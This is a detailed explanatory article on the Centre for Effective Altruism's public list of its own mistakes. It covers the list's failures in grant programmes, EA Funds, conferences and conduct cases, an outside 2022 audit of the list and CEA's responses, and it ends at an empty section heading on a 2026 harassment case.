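# The Centre for Effective Altruism's public list of mistakes and the criticism of its central role

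## What is the Centre for Effective Altruism, and why does it publish its mistakes?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement. Its followers use evidence and reason to work out how they can help others most, and then act on the answer, mainly through their donations and choice of career. Its best-known causes are global health and poverty, animal welfare, and the prevention of global catastrophes, including any that artificial intelligence might cause. The movement has no formal membership. William MacAskill, one of its founders, wrote in *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* that nobody owns the brand or the core ideas and that anyone can call themselves part of it.

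The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), based in Oxford, provides much of what this loose movement shares. It runs the main conferences and online forum, supports local groups and hands out grants. It also keeps a public web page listing its own mistakes, which is unusual for a charity.

### Origins and a shared name

MacAskill and Toby Ord, both philosophers at the University of Oxford, founded CEA in 2012 as a legal home for two existing projects: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Members of both projects had met in late 2011 to choose CEA's name, and the effective altruism movement later took its name from CEA's. For its first few years, CEA was little more than an umbrella organisation. In 2015 and 2016 it began to run projects centrally, including the EA Global conferences, and in 2018 it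 launched a new version of the EA Forum.

The history is hard to follow because "CEA" long meant both a registered charity, which housed a growing number of projects, and the project within it that ran conferences and supported groups. In 2022 the charity took the name Effective Ventures (EV) and the project kept the old one. In the forum post *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Caleb, Zach and Oscar, managers of the two projects named in the title, explain the overlap in a footnote and add, "Confusing, we know." The Charity Commission's *Governance* entry for Effective Ventures Foundation lists "Centre for Effective Altruism" as a previous name and still lists "CEA" as a working name. Anyone reading criticism of "CEA" from before 2022 has to check whether the critic meant the charity or the project.

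EV has been winding down since December 2023, when its leadership announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that each of its projects would become an independent legal entity. FTX was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent EA donor later convicted of fraud. After it collapsed in 2022, EV faced claims from FTX's bankruptcy, and it announced the change once it had settled them. The Centre for Effective Altruism announced its own separation in January 2024, in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*.

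Caleb and colleagues set 1 July 2025 as the target date for CEA to leave EV, but CEA missed it. Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive Zachary Robinson and its chief of staff, reported in February 2026 that CEA was still a project of EV and now hoped to leave in early to mid-2026. CEA was by then EV's last project, and a reader asked why it should still bother to leave. The reply was that the structure was a burden, because EV needs one chief executive in Britain and another in the United States, whereas an independent CEA would need only one.

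It is unclear whether the separation has since happened. The Centre for Effective Altruism's legal notice still described it as an EV project in April 2026, and CEA does not appear to have announced a completed separation, so it probably remained legally part of EV at least into the spring of 2026. EV was still on the charity register in July, but this is weak evidence, since EV could stay registered for some time after its last project left.

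### What it runs, and who pays

Giving What We Can's donor profile, *Centre for Effective Altruism*, describes CEA's current programmes. CEA runs EA Global and supports the EAGx conferences, which local organisers put on. It funds and advises local groups, of which there are hundreds. It maintains and moderates the EA Forum, publishes a newsletter with tens of thousands of subscribers, runs the introductory website effectivealtruism.org and teaches online courses. A community health team handles complaints and interpersonal problems, and a communications team deals with the press. Since mid-2025 CEA has also run EA Funds again, which pools donations and regrants them through four funds, one each for global development, animal welfare, the long-term future and the infrastructure of the EA community.

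The Centre is a mid-sized charity. Zach and Oscar put its 2025 operating costs at $21.8 million, excluding the money EA Funds gives away. Core staff rose from 42 to 66 that year, though 13 of the 38 people who joined came from EV's operations team or EA Funds.

Accounts differ on how much authority these programmes give CEA. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, describes CEA as supporting the movement without directing it, and adds that EA has no leader or spokesperson. CEA describes its own role more strongly, as "stewardship", which Zach and Oscar define partly as "playing a leading role setting and steering towards common goals".

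CEA's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *Centre for Effective Altruism*, an entry on CEA's own EA Forum, lists the funding it had received by August 2022 as over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $14 million from the Future Fund, which was FTX's philanthropic arm, and a little over $450,000 from EA Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied about 70 per cent of the money from those three sources, and the Future Fund ceased to exist a few months later when FTX failed. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for CEA's exit from EV, and its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a grant of $460,000 to the British charity and a parallel grant to the American one.

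That grant came from a programme called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. This matters because CEA serves a community with several causes, and its largest backer has funded it under the heading of one of them. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile essay by Jacob Davis in Jacobin, calls Coefficient Giving the dominant EA grant-maker. It reports that nearly $490 million of the funder's roughly $840 million in grants for 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, and about $150 million to global health and development. Robinson told Agence France-Presse that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. Both can be right, because Robinson was describing the whole movement's funding and Davis a single funder's. For CEA's own budget, though, the single funder's figures are the relevant ones. CEA's leaders accept that depending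 on one source is a risk for the movement, and they have made diversifying EA funding a goal.

### To whom CEA answers

EV's trustees are legally responsible for the projects inside EV. According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry, they may decide from time to time which exclusively charitable purposes the charity pursues, with the effectiveness of charities given as a particular example. A regulator could step in if funds were misused or a purpose was not charitable, but it would have no obvious ground to act over a badly run conference or a slow reply to a grant applicant.

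The Charity Commission's *Charity overview* shows that the British charity has three trustees. Based on filings at Companies House, the registry of British companies, they appear to be Lincoln Quirk, Eli Rose and Patrick Gruban. The filings also list each of them as a "person with significant control", a label that British law applies to, among others, anyone who holds more than a quarter of a company's votes. This is to be expected where the trustees are the only voting members. All three joined the board in May 2023 or later, so the people now legally responsible for CEA were not trustees when most of the events on its list of mistakes took place. MacAskill left the board in September 2023.

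According to CEA's mistakes page, the board supervises the chief executive through one designated trustee, who meets the chief executive regularly and writes a review twice a year with input from the other trustees. Donors can also exert pressure by withholding money, and because one donor dominates, that donor holds most of this leverage. Other outside evaluators have fairly close ties to CEA. Longview, a charity evaluator that has made grants to CEA, and Giving What We Can both used to be part of EV too, as Giving What We Can discloses in its profile.

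The people who use CEA's services have no vote in how it is run. One participant in a forum thread, *Debate poll*, proposed that national EA organisations send delegates to an international assembly, which would elect CEA's board. For now, people who attend the conferences, post on the forum or depend on a grant can complain, argue in public or leave. Knowing what has gone wrong helps them do any of these, and CEA offers that information on its mistakes page.

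### The page as a document

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we’ve made* is a single long web page. CEA gives three reasons for it:

- to acknowledge the ways its mistakes have affected other people;
- to share information about problems that readers may have observed in its work;
- to help readers assess whether its corrective measures are adequate.

The list is formatted to help readers assess CEA's remedies, which takes more detail than acknowledging harm does. Readers need to know what failed, when, whom it affected and what CEA then changed. CEA opens with two "underlying problems" that it thinks contributed to many of the others: it ran too many projects, and it changed leaders too often with too little board oversight. Specific problems follow, grouped by programme or subject. A typical entry has a title with a range of years, a paragraph headed "How we fell short", and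 another headed "Current status" or "Steps we took to improve". In one of the smallest, CEA says that an inbox for conference admissions went unread for 36 days in 2021 and that several people now monitor it.

The entry on FTX does not follow this pattern, as it has no "How we fell short" part. Instead, CEA reports that the law firm Mintz conducted an investigation, which CEA calls independent, and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud. The page ends by referring readers to an outside critique from September 2022, which CEA calls thorough.

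CEA acknowledges that its list is incomplete. The list may be missing mistakes from CEA's early years, because no current staff member worked there then. It mostly covers mistakes that affected people outside the organisation, such as community members, group organisers and donors, rather than CEA's own employees. CEA does not try to record every inefficiency in its projects. For Giving What We Can and EA Funds, the list covers only 2016 to 2020, when CEA ran them. CEA advises readers to look directly at what it has produced "rather than just taking our word for things", and invites them to send in mistakes it has missed.

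Because of these limits, the page would list a missed deadline that annoyed grant applicants but might never list a programme that ran smoothly for years and achieved little, since nobody outside CEA would have a grievance to report. The latter failure is arguably more serious for a charity that aims to do the most good with each pound, and CEA excludes much of it by design. The limited coverage of staff problems also matters, because bad management often affects outsiders only later, through slow replies and abandoned projects.

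### GiveWell's older log

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective to donors, kept a public list of its mistakes years before CEA did. An older version of its page, since replaced, has entries that begin in 2006 and 2007 and run to the end of 2014. Like CEA's, GiveWell's entries have a paragraph headed "How we fell short" followed by the steps taken to improve, and GiveWell asks readers, in almost the same words as CEA, to get in touch about other items that should be listed. CEA's page does not credit GiveWell, but the shared wording makes it very likely that CEA borrowed from it.

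GiveWell ranked its mistakes by seriousness, with twelve major issues followed by 32 smaller ones. The first major issue was that in December 2007 its founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted GiveWell in blog comments without properly disclosing who they were, and in some cases deliberately hid their identities. GiveWell gave their first names in the entry, called the conduct wrong, and recorded that its board had imposed penalties and published the audio of the meeting. CEA sorts its entries by programme instead, so readers have to judge for themselves how serious each mistake was.

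GiveWell's log also covered a wider range of mistakes. It included premature hiring, too much staff time spent on internal policies, seven months in which nobody noticed that the website had stopped counting visitors, and a research report that took far more work than it was worth. Under its stated limits, CEA would have to list few of these. Some of GiveWell's entries contain remarks such as "as of this writing (July 2010)", which show that staff wrote them while the problem was still recent or unresolved.

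### When the page appeared and how it grew

It is unclear when CEA first published its page, because CEA gives no date of first publication and no version history. The earliest dated record is an online bibliography's entry for *Our mistakes* (2021), the page's former title, though CEA may well have had a page before then. The abstract in that entry contains the page's current opening sentences, so the introduction has changed little since 2021.

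CEA kept adding to the page for a while, with entries on an online course and a question-answering service from 2022, the quality of discussion on the forum in early 2023, and the community health team's handling of complaints about Owen Cotton-Barratt, which also runs to 2023. CEA gives January 2024 as the date of the last update, but in the passage on leadership it states in the past tense that Robinson took over as chief executive in February 2024. Either someone wrote that line in advance or someone edited the page later without changing the date. The page now carries a notice that CEA does not actively maintain it.

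## Which failures has it admitted in its grants, events and communications?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) names two underlying problems, too many projects and too many changes of leader, which both date from the late 2010s. It lists ten projects that took up significant staff time at the start of 2019, when it had a staff of 20. They were EA Global, the EAGx conferences, the EA Forum, EA Funds, Giving What We Can, community health, support for local groups, a meeting of invited leaders, and two grant programmes. EA Grants paid individuals and small projects, and Community Building Grants paid the organisers of local groups. CEA now thinks it should have started fewer projects and ended the unsuccessful ones earlier. It closed some of them without a detailed public evaluation because it was short of staff, and it still thinks that was the right trade-off.

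Between 2016 and 2019 CEA had five executive directors or chief executives. Some of this turnover came from its change in 2016 from an umbrella organisation to one with its own projects. CEA attributes the rest to unspecified "various reasons". It often changed its view of which projects to take on, and the board gave new leaders less guidance than CEA now thinks they needed. Max Dalton became interim director in January 2019, and the trustees confirmed him that October after CEA's first in-depth search for the role. He stayed until February 2023.

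These two causes explain the earlier failures better than the later ones. By the end of 2020, CEA had a settled leader, had closed EA Grants, and had handed Giving What We Can and EA Funds to managers who reported directly to the board. Several of the failures CEA lists, including the most serious one about personal conduct, happened or continued after that.

### Grants to individuals and local groups

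The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) opened EA Grants in June 2017. Its *Effective Altruism Grants project update* (2017) reports that the first round drew 722 applications, far more than CEA had expected. Staff rejected 413 at first reading, interviewed 63 applicants and chose 22 to fund, allocating £369,924. The round took about 740 hours of staff time. CEA estimated that it had distributed £600 for each hour worked, against roughly £20,000 at Open Philanthropy, but thought the comparison had limited meaning, partly because much of the time had gone into building a grants process from scratch.

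In the update's section on mistakes, CEA admitted that it had not advertised the round widely until just before the deadline, had not kept applicants properly informed of delays, and had invited applications for degree costs that its charitable purposes did not allow it to pay. One member of the assessing team was also an applicant, which CEA listed under "difficulties" rather than mistakes. CEA kept him out of all discussion of his application and hid his score from him.

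CEA wrote in 2017 that it should have told all applicants about every timetable change, immediately and in writing. It did worse in 2018, when it several times announced that a grant round would open at a particular time and then did not open it. This also misled people about whether the community needed other sources of funding.

Nicole Ross (2019), whom CEA hired in December 2018 as the grants programme's first full-time manager, gives the fullest account of what had gone wrong. Until then, various staff had managed the grants alongside other jobs. They kept no well-organized record of who had applied, which applications were still under evaluation, or which ones CEA had approved. Staff sometimes promised people grants verbally without recording the promise, so CEA had trouble working out who it owed money to. CEA had spent many hours building a process in 2017, but Ross found that it had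 never had the full infrastructure to run the programme.

People waiting for payment suffered most. Ross first wrote that payments had been up to six months late, but corrected this after learning that one recipient had waited about a year. Ross added that there could have been others. Some recipients got into financial or career difficulties, partly because of the delays. Ross apologised on CEA's behalf and said the programme had caused "significant harm". By late 2019, CEA could routinely pay within a month of receiving correct bank details.

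Ross also thought that CEA had failed to explain how EA Grants fitted in with other funders. A reader disagreed, saying that earlier managers had clearly described it as a major source of money for new projects, but the programme never lived up to that description. Ross replied that she agreed with many of the reader's points. The reader's criticism is harsher than hers, since clearer wording would not have fixed a programme that could not deliver what was promised.

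CEA also never published an assessment of what the grants achieved, though it had committed to one several times. It concedes that regular assessment "would very likely have produced a more effective programme". Ross wrote a few lines about the grants made before she arrived, calling some exciting, some promising, some impossible to judge from the information available, and some worrying. She said she would publish a write-up of her own 11 grants, which totalled about $150,000, but it never appeared. In April 2020 EA Grants stopped considering new grants and sent applicants to EA Funds.

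Community Building Grants had similar problems between 2018 and 2021. CEA launched the programme more slowly than it had expected and gave out substantially less money than it had said it would. Many recipients also expected coaching or professional development, which CEA did not have the staff to provide. In July 2020 CEA said that applications would reopen "around January 2021". It later decided not to reopen them, but did not update group leaders on the timetable until March. CEA still defends the decision and regrets only the delay in telling organisers, who were left waiting for applications to reopen.

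### Donors' money in EA Funds

In 2017, a fault in EA Funds' recurring payment system stopped thousands of dollars in donations from going through, and another fault caused some donations to be processed twice. CEA says it told donors as soon as it found the errors, and it fixed them by May 2017.

For the first 21 months, some of CEA's funds paid out less often than donors expected. Each fund had a single manager, and Nick Beckstead managed two. In April 2018 CEA said it would publish more information within a few weeks, but it did so only in August, after a community member had posted another public complaint. Donors often could not tell how much money a fund held, because the published balances were out of date. In October 2018 CEA added a website feature that drew the balances from its accounts, but the accounts lagged behind the payouts, so some figures were still wrong.

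CEA also gave donors too little information about risk. It did not say consistently whether a fund preferred well-evidenced grants or long shots, and some donors were surprised or unhappy to see where their money went. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended grants that fell outside the fund's implicit scope. The recommendations became public before CEA had finished its checks, and CEA never made the grants.

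The Centre for Effective Altruism asks donors to follow the evidence, so its most damaging admission about EA Funds is that in 2017 and 2018 it presented the project more favourably than the facts justified. It says it lowered its standard for success after the fact, promoted the funds prominently before they were ready, announced a workplace giving feature that it never launched, and played down criticism from the community.

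### Conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) publicly committed to a large number of attendees for EA Global in 2016, then had trouble with its email system and sold few tickets. To fill the event, staff sent marketing that CEA now calls dishonest. Some messages gave fake deadlines, and others went out under the names of people who had not checked the text.

Midway through admissions for the 2017 London conference, CEA decided to make the event more selective and turned away people who met the criteria it had first announced. Many of them remembered how hard CEA had pushed tickets the year before. CEA acknowledges that disagreement and confusion about admissions have continued.

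The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has at least become more candid about whom it wants at EA Global. In *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*, staff write that people who work in all kinds of jobs and donate have long been vital to the movement, but that EA Global is mostly for people making other kinds of decisions. They refer these donors to other options, including the EAGx conferences, which have broader admission standards and serve about twice as many people.

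Between 2016 and 2019, CEA was sometimes slow to answer the organisers of those EAGx conferences, or did not answer at all. The team behind the 2016 event in Berkeley called this a low point of the work. The admissions inbox that went unread in 2021 was for an EA Global event called Reconnect. CEA discovered the problem a week before the event and replied to every message, including those from people who had already written twice.

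### Neglected and abandoned projects

CEA merged with Giving What We Can in 2016 and then gave it little attention. From 2017 to 2020 Julia Wise was mainly responsible for it, on top of a full-time job in community health. The form for signing the pledge did not work for two weeks in 2017. Members waited more than a year for a new donation platform to offer recurring donations, as the old one had. CEA thinks a dedicated team would probably have recruited more members and raised more money. This is one of the few entries in which CEA estimates a loss to the people the donations would have helped, though it gives no figure.

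CEA made an earlier mistake with the same project. Between 2014 and 2017, it encouraged student groups to run pledge drives, and some young people promised a share of their income for the rest of their careers without anyone encouraging them to think it through.

CEA ended other projects without announcing it properly. In 2017 it promised local groups an online platform, then cancelled it the next year without promptly telling them. In January 2022 it opened the EA Librarian, a service that answered questions about effective altruism, and said it aimed to publish a selection of answers every two weeks. One person waited more than three weeks for a reply. CEA ended the service in May and announced this publicly only in a footnote to a team update. It also admits that it rarely updated its introductory website before 2022, and that its first attempt at proactive press work, in 2021, started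 about nine months late.

CEA also paid too little attention to the EA Forum. From April 2022, posts about the community began to grow faster than posts on other subjects. CEA made them slightly less prominent but did not check whether this had worked. After FTX collapsed, the arguments got worse, the number of downvotes doubled, and CEA feared that people now saw the forum as "the place for drama".

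### Conduct and confidentiality

In 2016 CEA sponsored the Pareto Fellowship, a programme for promising students and people early in their careers. Two staff in the United States ran it with little oversight from CEA's leadership. Some applicants reported that the interviews were unprofessional and made them deeply uncomfortable. Leverage Research, which had started the conference series that grew into EA Global, and its sister organisation Paradigm Academy provided the location and much of the programme. Fellows generally rated this content well, but some had not expected there to be so much of it and felt uneasy.

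One of the staff leading the fellowship also appeared to plan a romantic relationship with a fellow. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) calls this unwise because of the difference in power, but says as far as it knows no harm resulted and nobody broke its formal policy. CEA promised a "detailed review" of the fellowship and never delivered it. By the time it made the promise, the programme was over and the staff involved had gone, so there may have been nobody left who knew enough to write it. CEA now thinks too much time has passed for a review to be worthwhile.

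Part of Wise's job was to hear community members' problems in confidence. She knows of two occasions, in 2018 and 2021, when she accidentally broke that confidence. In one case she forwarded a draft critique of a book by MacAskill to someone on his team, although the critic had asked her not to share it. She explained that she had thought of it as a document to review and had forgotten the request. Wise and Low write in *Contact people for the EA community* that Wise had handled about 135 confidential situations in six years. Two breaches in 135 is a low rate, but it counts only the breaches she found out about.

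In its short entry on Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of the British charity until February 2023, CEA says that some of the community health team knew from 2021 of concerns that his behaviour made women uncomfortable. It says that Wise spoke to him and some of his colleagues, but that this was not enough. Effective Ventures published much fuller findings in 2024, after an investigation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. EV's boards concluded that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that he had caused substantial harm. They called this sexual misconduct and banned him from EV's activities for two years. Cotton-Barratt said that his actions had been wrong and harmful and that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression, though one of them had confused him.

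The boards mainly criticized the community health team for lacking rules. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt. The boards found no clear evidence that this had unduly biased her, but no policy required her to hand the case to a colleague or specified when she should inform the boards. She alerted the full boards only after a *Time* magazine article had described him without naming him. Ross, who had become her manager, knew only part of the story. The boards considered firing or suspending staff but decided that neither the intent nor the impact of the mistakes warranted it. They ordered the team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a case, for EV's lawyers to approve. CEA mentions the investigation in its own entry and admits that the team's policies and structure had not kept pace with its growth. It adds that the team has been strengthening both since early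 2023, and links to the boards' post for their findings.

In reply to that post, Wise listed things she wished she had done, such as asking the women whether she could get a second opinion, and contacting a woman whom Cotton-Barratt believed he had made uncomfortable. One reader objected that these were lessons from hindsight, and asked what would have helped the team notice the problem before such a serious failure. Wise answered that caseworkers now check important cases with one another, which had helped in various situations. That is a reasonable answer, because a second person could have spotted the conflict of interest without hindsight.

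CEA admits no mistake of its own over FTX. The Mintz investigation drew on dozens of interviews and tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud. Halperin, who led the investigation at EV's request, adds that testimony at Bankman-Fried's trial was consistent with this. The finding is reassuring only about what people knew. CEA's summary does not address whether anyone at EV was careless about a donor and should have been more wary. CEA also does not mention that the British charity returned about $4.2 million under a settlement, which the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* into the charity records.

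### Which remedies can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check only some of CEA's remedies. The table lists what CEA says it has done about the main failures and how far outsiders could verify each remedy.

| Failure | Remedy that CEA reports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date fund balances | Staff record payouts in the accounts when they publish payout reports | Whether balances match the reports |
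| Slow payouts from EA Funds | Teams of managers, and three grant rounds a year for three funds | The dates of published grants |
| Confusion over EA Global admissions | Fuller explanations of the criteria | The explanations, but not individual decisions |
| Poor discussion on the forum | A separate section for posts about the community | The forum's front page |
| Overstretched Community Building Grants | Support for selected locations only; other groups can apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund | Which groups receive money |
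| Unread admissions inbox | Several people monitor it | Only how quickly CEA replies |
| Dishonest conference marketing | The staff involved no longer work at CEA | Little beyond their departure |
| No assessment of EA Grants | CEA closed the programme | Only the closure |
| Overly favourable presentation of EA Funds | CEA "addressed" the mistakes and made the project independent | Only the move |

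CEA's practical repairs are easier to check than its responses to failures of honesty and judgement, where it relies more on staff departures. Staff who leave take their habits with them, but CEA does not say who approved the 2016 emails or what would stop a new team under pressure to sell tickets from sending similar ones. It says the Pareto Fellowship's staff left for reasons mostly unrelated to the programme, so their departure was not mainly a response to what happened there. CEA also reports a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and a standard process for assessing applicants, which would address the complaints if staff follow them.

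CEA missed deadlines in both grant programmes. In response, by default it now shares timelines and budgets only once it is reasonably confident of meeting them. This should mean fewer broken promises, but it also gives applicants less information to plan with and critics fewer commitments to hold CEA to.

Moving a project out of CEA can help fix its problems. Giving What We Can, for example, got a full-time director in 2020, who rebuilt its website and began holding events for members. CEA relies on this remedy much more in its entries about EA Funds. Five of the seven end with the same sentence, that CEA made EA Funds independent in 2020, and a sixth has the same sentence but names Giving What We Can, apparently by mistake. CEA took EA Funds back in mid-2025, but the sentence is still on the page.

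## How complete and accurate is the list?

The most thorough public check on the list is probably an outside critique from September 2022, which CEA links to at the bottom of its mistakes page. The critique's anonymous author, a donor to EA Funds, entered it in a contest for criticism of EA.

The auditor took CEA's community-building projects one at a time, oldest first, and listed the problems with each. The auditor relied mostly on public sources, chiefly CEA's website and years of posts and comments on the EA Forum, and compared what CEA had promised with what it later did, and then with what it admitted on its mistakes page. Staff of CEA, Giving What We Can and EA Funds commented on drafts without knowing who had written them. Max Dalton, then CEA's executive director, confirmed that CEA had a chance to check the facts.

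This method works well for finding broken promises, which can be checked against public records. It is less suited to explaining why a project failed or measuring how much good it did, because the auditor could not see CEA's internal data. The auditor also said little about CEA's successes, reasoning that the community already understood those better. The audit is therefore a good way to check the list, though it gives a poor picture of CEA's overall value.

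The auditor concluded that the page "generally understates the number, degree, and duration of CEA's mistakes". CEA had left out some major failures and played down the effects of others. It had also given some problems end dates that were too early. For example, it first wrote that running too many projects was a problem only until 2016. The auditor thought such a page could be "worse than nothing", because it can make an organisation look open to criticism when little has changed. The auditor advised CEA to make the page meaningful or remove it, but acknowledged in a footnote that it was still useful as a record of how CEA describes its mistakes.

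### Three grant programmes with the same faults

The auditor's main example is a series of three programmes meant to fund the EA community. CEA launched the first, EA Ventures, in February 2015 to test whether people would start new organisations if they heard that funding was available. EA Ventures had no money of its own. Staff scored applicants on three criteria and 21 sub-criteria, then introduced the successful ones to a network of more than 20 funders, who were free to refuse. By the end of 2015, about 100 people or groups had applied, and funders had given about $100,000 through the programme. Four staff members worked on it alongside other duties.

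CEA closed EA Ventures in 2016 without telling the community. Kerry Vaughan, one of the project's founders, still described it as active at a conference that August, and the first public acknowledgement the auditor could find was a forum comment from February 2017. Several people asked for a post-mortem, but CEA never published one. Vaughan later said that there were fewer exciting projects than expected, although in June 2015 he had written that the number and quality of applications exceeded his expectations. In 2017 he also told a panel on failed projects that anyone giving money away needs to have it in the bank first.

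In the comments on the audit, Vaughan objected that the lack of committed funding had never been secret, since the launch announcement told funders they could decline any project. He accepted that he should have closed the programme more cleanly, with a write-up. The auditor apologised for any suggestion of something "untoward" but still thought the conflicting accounts needed explaining.

CEA did learn the most obvious lesson, securing £500,000 before it opened EA Grants as a successor in 2017, but other faults recurred. In December 2017 it announced that EA Grants would reopen with year-round applications and a budget of at least £2 million, but it did not start looking for a full-time manager until July 2018. In spring 2018 Nick Beckstead, a CEA trustee, advised people with small projects to apply to EA Grants. At the time, the programme considered only people whom others had referred,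 which ordinary applicants were unlikely to know if a trustee did not.

CEA also repeatedly delayed a review of the impact of Community Building Grants, a programme it opened in early 2018. It promised the review for the first half of 2019, then for August, then for the end of the year. In October 2019 it said it did not plan to publish one before the end of 2020.

According to the auditor, the two later programmes gave out about $2 million in 2018 and 2019, against about $6 million intended. The auditor does not show the calculation, but other figures in the audit give similar totals. For 2018, CEA planned about $2.6 million for EA Grants and gave about $850,000. For 2019, it budgeted $3.7 million for the two programmes together. It gave about $875,000 through Community Building Grants and less than $200,000 through EA Grants, counting the first months of 2020. In total, CEA gave about $1.9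 million of the $6.3 million it planned.

The total leaves out Community Building Grants for 2018, for which the auditor gives neither a target nor a result. CEA did not publish separate budgets for 2019, so outsiders cannot tell which programme fell further short that year. The gap was still large for a community of this size. The EA Grants shortfall for 2018 alone was $1.75 million, as much as the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund together granted that year.

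EA Grants harmed people who had planned around grants that never arrived. Some donors also took a lack of support from the programme as a sign that a project was not worth funding, although its organisers had been unable to apply. The unspent money was not necessarily wasted, since CEA could have used it elsewhere.

### How much did neglect slow Giving What We Can?

The auditor also faulted CEA for mentioning only minor consequences, such as faults on the website, when it admitted neglecting Giving What We Can. In September 2018 Rob Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, had estimated that the neglect slowed membership growth by 25 to 70 per cent. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how fast membership would otherwise have grown. The head of Giving What We Can at the time commented on Wiblin's post and did not dispute the explanation.

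CEA's review of 2017 instead attributed the slowdown to a deliberate change, from recruiting as many members as possible to asking people to treat the pledge as a serious lifetime commitment. The auditor thought neglect, this change, or both could have caused the slowdown. If the change mattered, neglect explains less of the slowdown than Wiblin's figures suggest.

Better evaluation might have settled the question, but as of 2022 Giving What We Can's latest impact report still relied on donations from 2009 to 2014. The report estimated that a pledge was worth $73,000 over a lifetime, a figure Dalton cited when he set out CEA's plans for 2021. It also estimated that about 6 per cent of members stopped keeping the pledge. A 2019 analysis of survey data found that about 40 per cent of self-described members had not reported donations consistent with keeping it. Some of them may have given without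 reporting it, but the difference is large enough to make the old estimate of a pledge's value unreliable.

### Dalton's reply

The auditor credited the managers in place since 2019 with significant progress. They had more staff and fewer projects, and kept more of their public commitments. Many of the problems in the audit predated them. Dalton called the audit "incredibly thorough" and disputed little of its account of the past. Dalton and the auditor disagreed mainly about how much CEA should tell the public.

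CEA evaluated some of its programmes, but Dalton prioritised reporting to the board and major funders over publishing the results. He doubted that public reports were worth the staff time, especially as they would often involve sensitive data. He thought new staff were more useful in the programmes, and said recent hires had helped CEA roughly quadruple its capacity at events that year. He also declined to publish the internal assessments of EA Grants, because he thought the programme had been too flawed for other grant-makers to learn much from them.

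The auditor wanted a public dashboard of CEA's commitments. Dalton said CEA had kept an internal one in 2019 but now generally avoided making public commitments about its plans. The auditor replied that this did not help people who needed to plan around CEA, and suggested that CEA give cautious date ranges and update them promptly.

Dalton's point about cost is reasonable for a full evaluation, but much less so for the short summary of EA Grants that the auditor suggested as a minimum. The summary would have given the number and value of the grants in each category of Ross's brief review, from exciting to worrying. The auditor also had a strong argument for openness, since an outsider working almost entirely from public information had found problems that CEA said it had not known about.

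Dalton also relied on an Open Philanthropy survey as evidence that CEA's work with local groups was worth doing. The auditor replied that the survey might show that groups were valuable, but not which of CEA's services helped them. A member of CEA's groups team partly agreed, writing that CEA was unsure how many of the people who got involved through groups would have done so anyway.

### What CEA corrected

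CEA revised its page around the time the audit appeared, so some of the auditor's complaints were soon out of date. Dalton said the revision listed mistakes CEA had not previously known about. CEA had deliberately left out other items, some of which he regarded as "suboptimal" work rather than mistakes. The table compares the auditor's account of the earlier page with CEA's current one.

| Subject | Earlier page, according to the auditor | Present page |
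|---|---|---|
| Too many projects | Originally a problem only until 2016 | A problem from 2016 to 2020 |
| Reopening of EA Grants | One over-optimistic announcement | Several missed dates in 2018 |
| Giving What We Can | Minor effects of neglect | Probably slower growth in pledges and donations |
| Pareto Fellowship | Nothing about the promised review | CEA admits that it never delivered the review |
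| Online platform for groups | Nothing about the delays | A separate entry |
| Introductory website | Nothing about a reading list that omitted global poverty | A separate entry |
| Community Building Grants | One missed deadline | Also much less money than planned, but nothing about the delayed impact review |
| Amount given by EA Grants | Nothing about the shortfall | Still nothing |
| EA Ventures | Nothing about its failure to fund much | Still nothing |

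CEA accepted most of these criticisms, and the present page is clearly better than the one the auditor read. But it still omits EA Ventures, which makes EA Grants look like CEA's first attempt at funding small projects. CEA also gives no figures for the money its grant programmes failed to distribute, so readers cannot tell how far the programmes fell short.

The ranges of years are another improvement. An early version of the page said only that CEA had been too slow to distribute funds to student and local groups, and a reader complained that it gave no date or sense of scale. But some of the new dates are doubtful. CEA dates three of its problems with EA Funds from 2016, but the project did not open until February 2017.

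The end dates for EA Funds caused more disagreement. CEA wrote that its failure to update donors ended in 2019, but the auditor, who was a donor, was still receiving only sporadic emails in 2022. That year, two of the funds also published grant reports later than their managers had promised. Dalton replied that CEA had fixed these problems by about the time EA Funds became independent in 2020, and that they had returned once CEA no longer controlled it. CEA therefore limited the page to the years up to 2020. That limit was fair in 2022, but it stopped being fair when CEA took EA Funds back.

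### How the page has aged

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) no longer maintains the page, according to a notice on it, and some of the text looks half-edited. In the entry on FTX, CEA calls the behaviour of the exchange's executives "alleged" but mentions Bankman-Fried's conviction a few lines later. A sentence about choosing speakers for EA Global has a fragment of another sentence in the middle.

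The notice is honest and better than letting readers assume the list is current. But CEA still invites people to use the page to judge whether its remedies are adequate, and they cannot do this for anything since early 2024.

CEA still reports publicly on its work. *Building sustainable momentum* says that engagement with its programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, well above the targets of 7.5 to 10 per cent, after moderate decreases in 2023 and 2024. This shows whether CEA is meeting its goals, but it doesn't replace a record of what went wrong, whom it affected and what CEA did about it.

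### The 2026 harassment case

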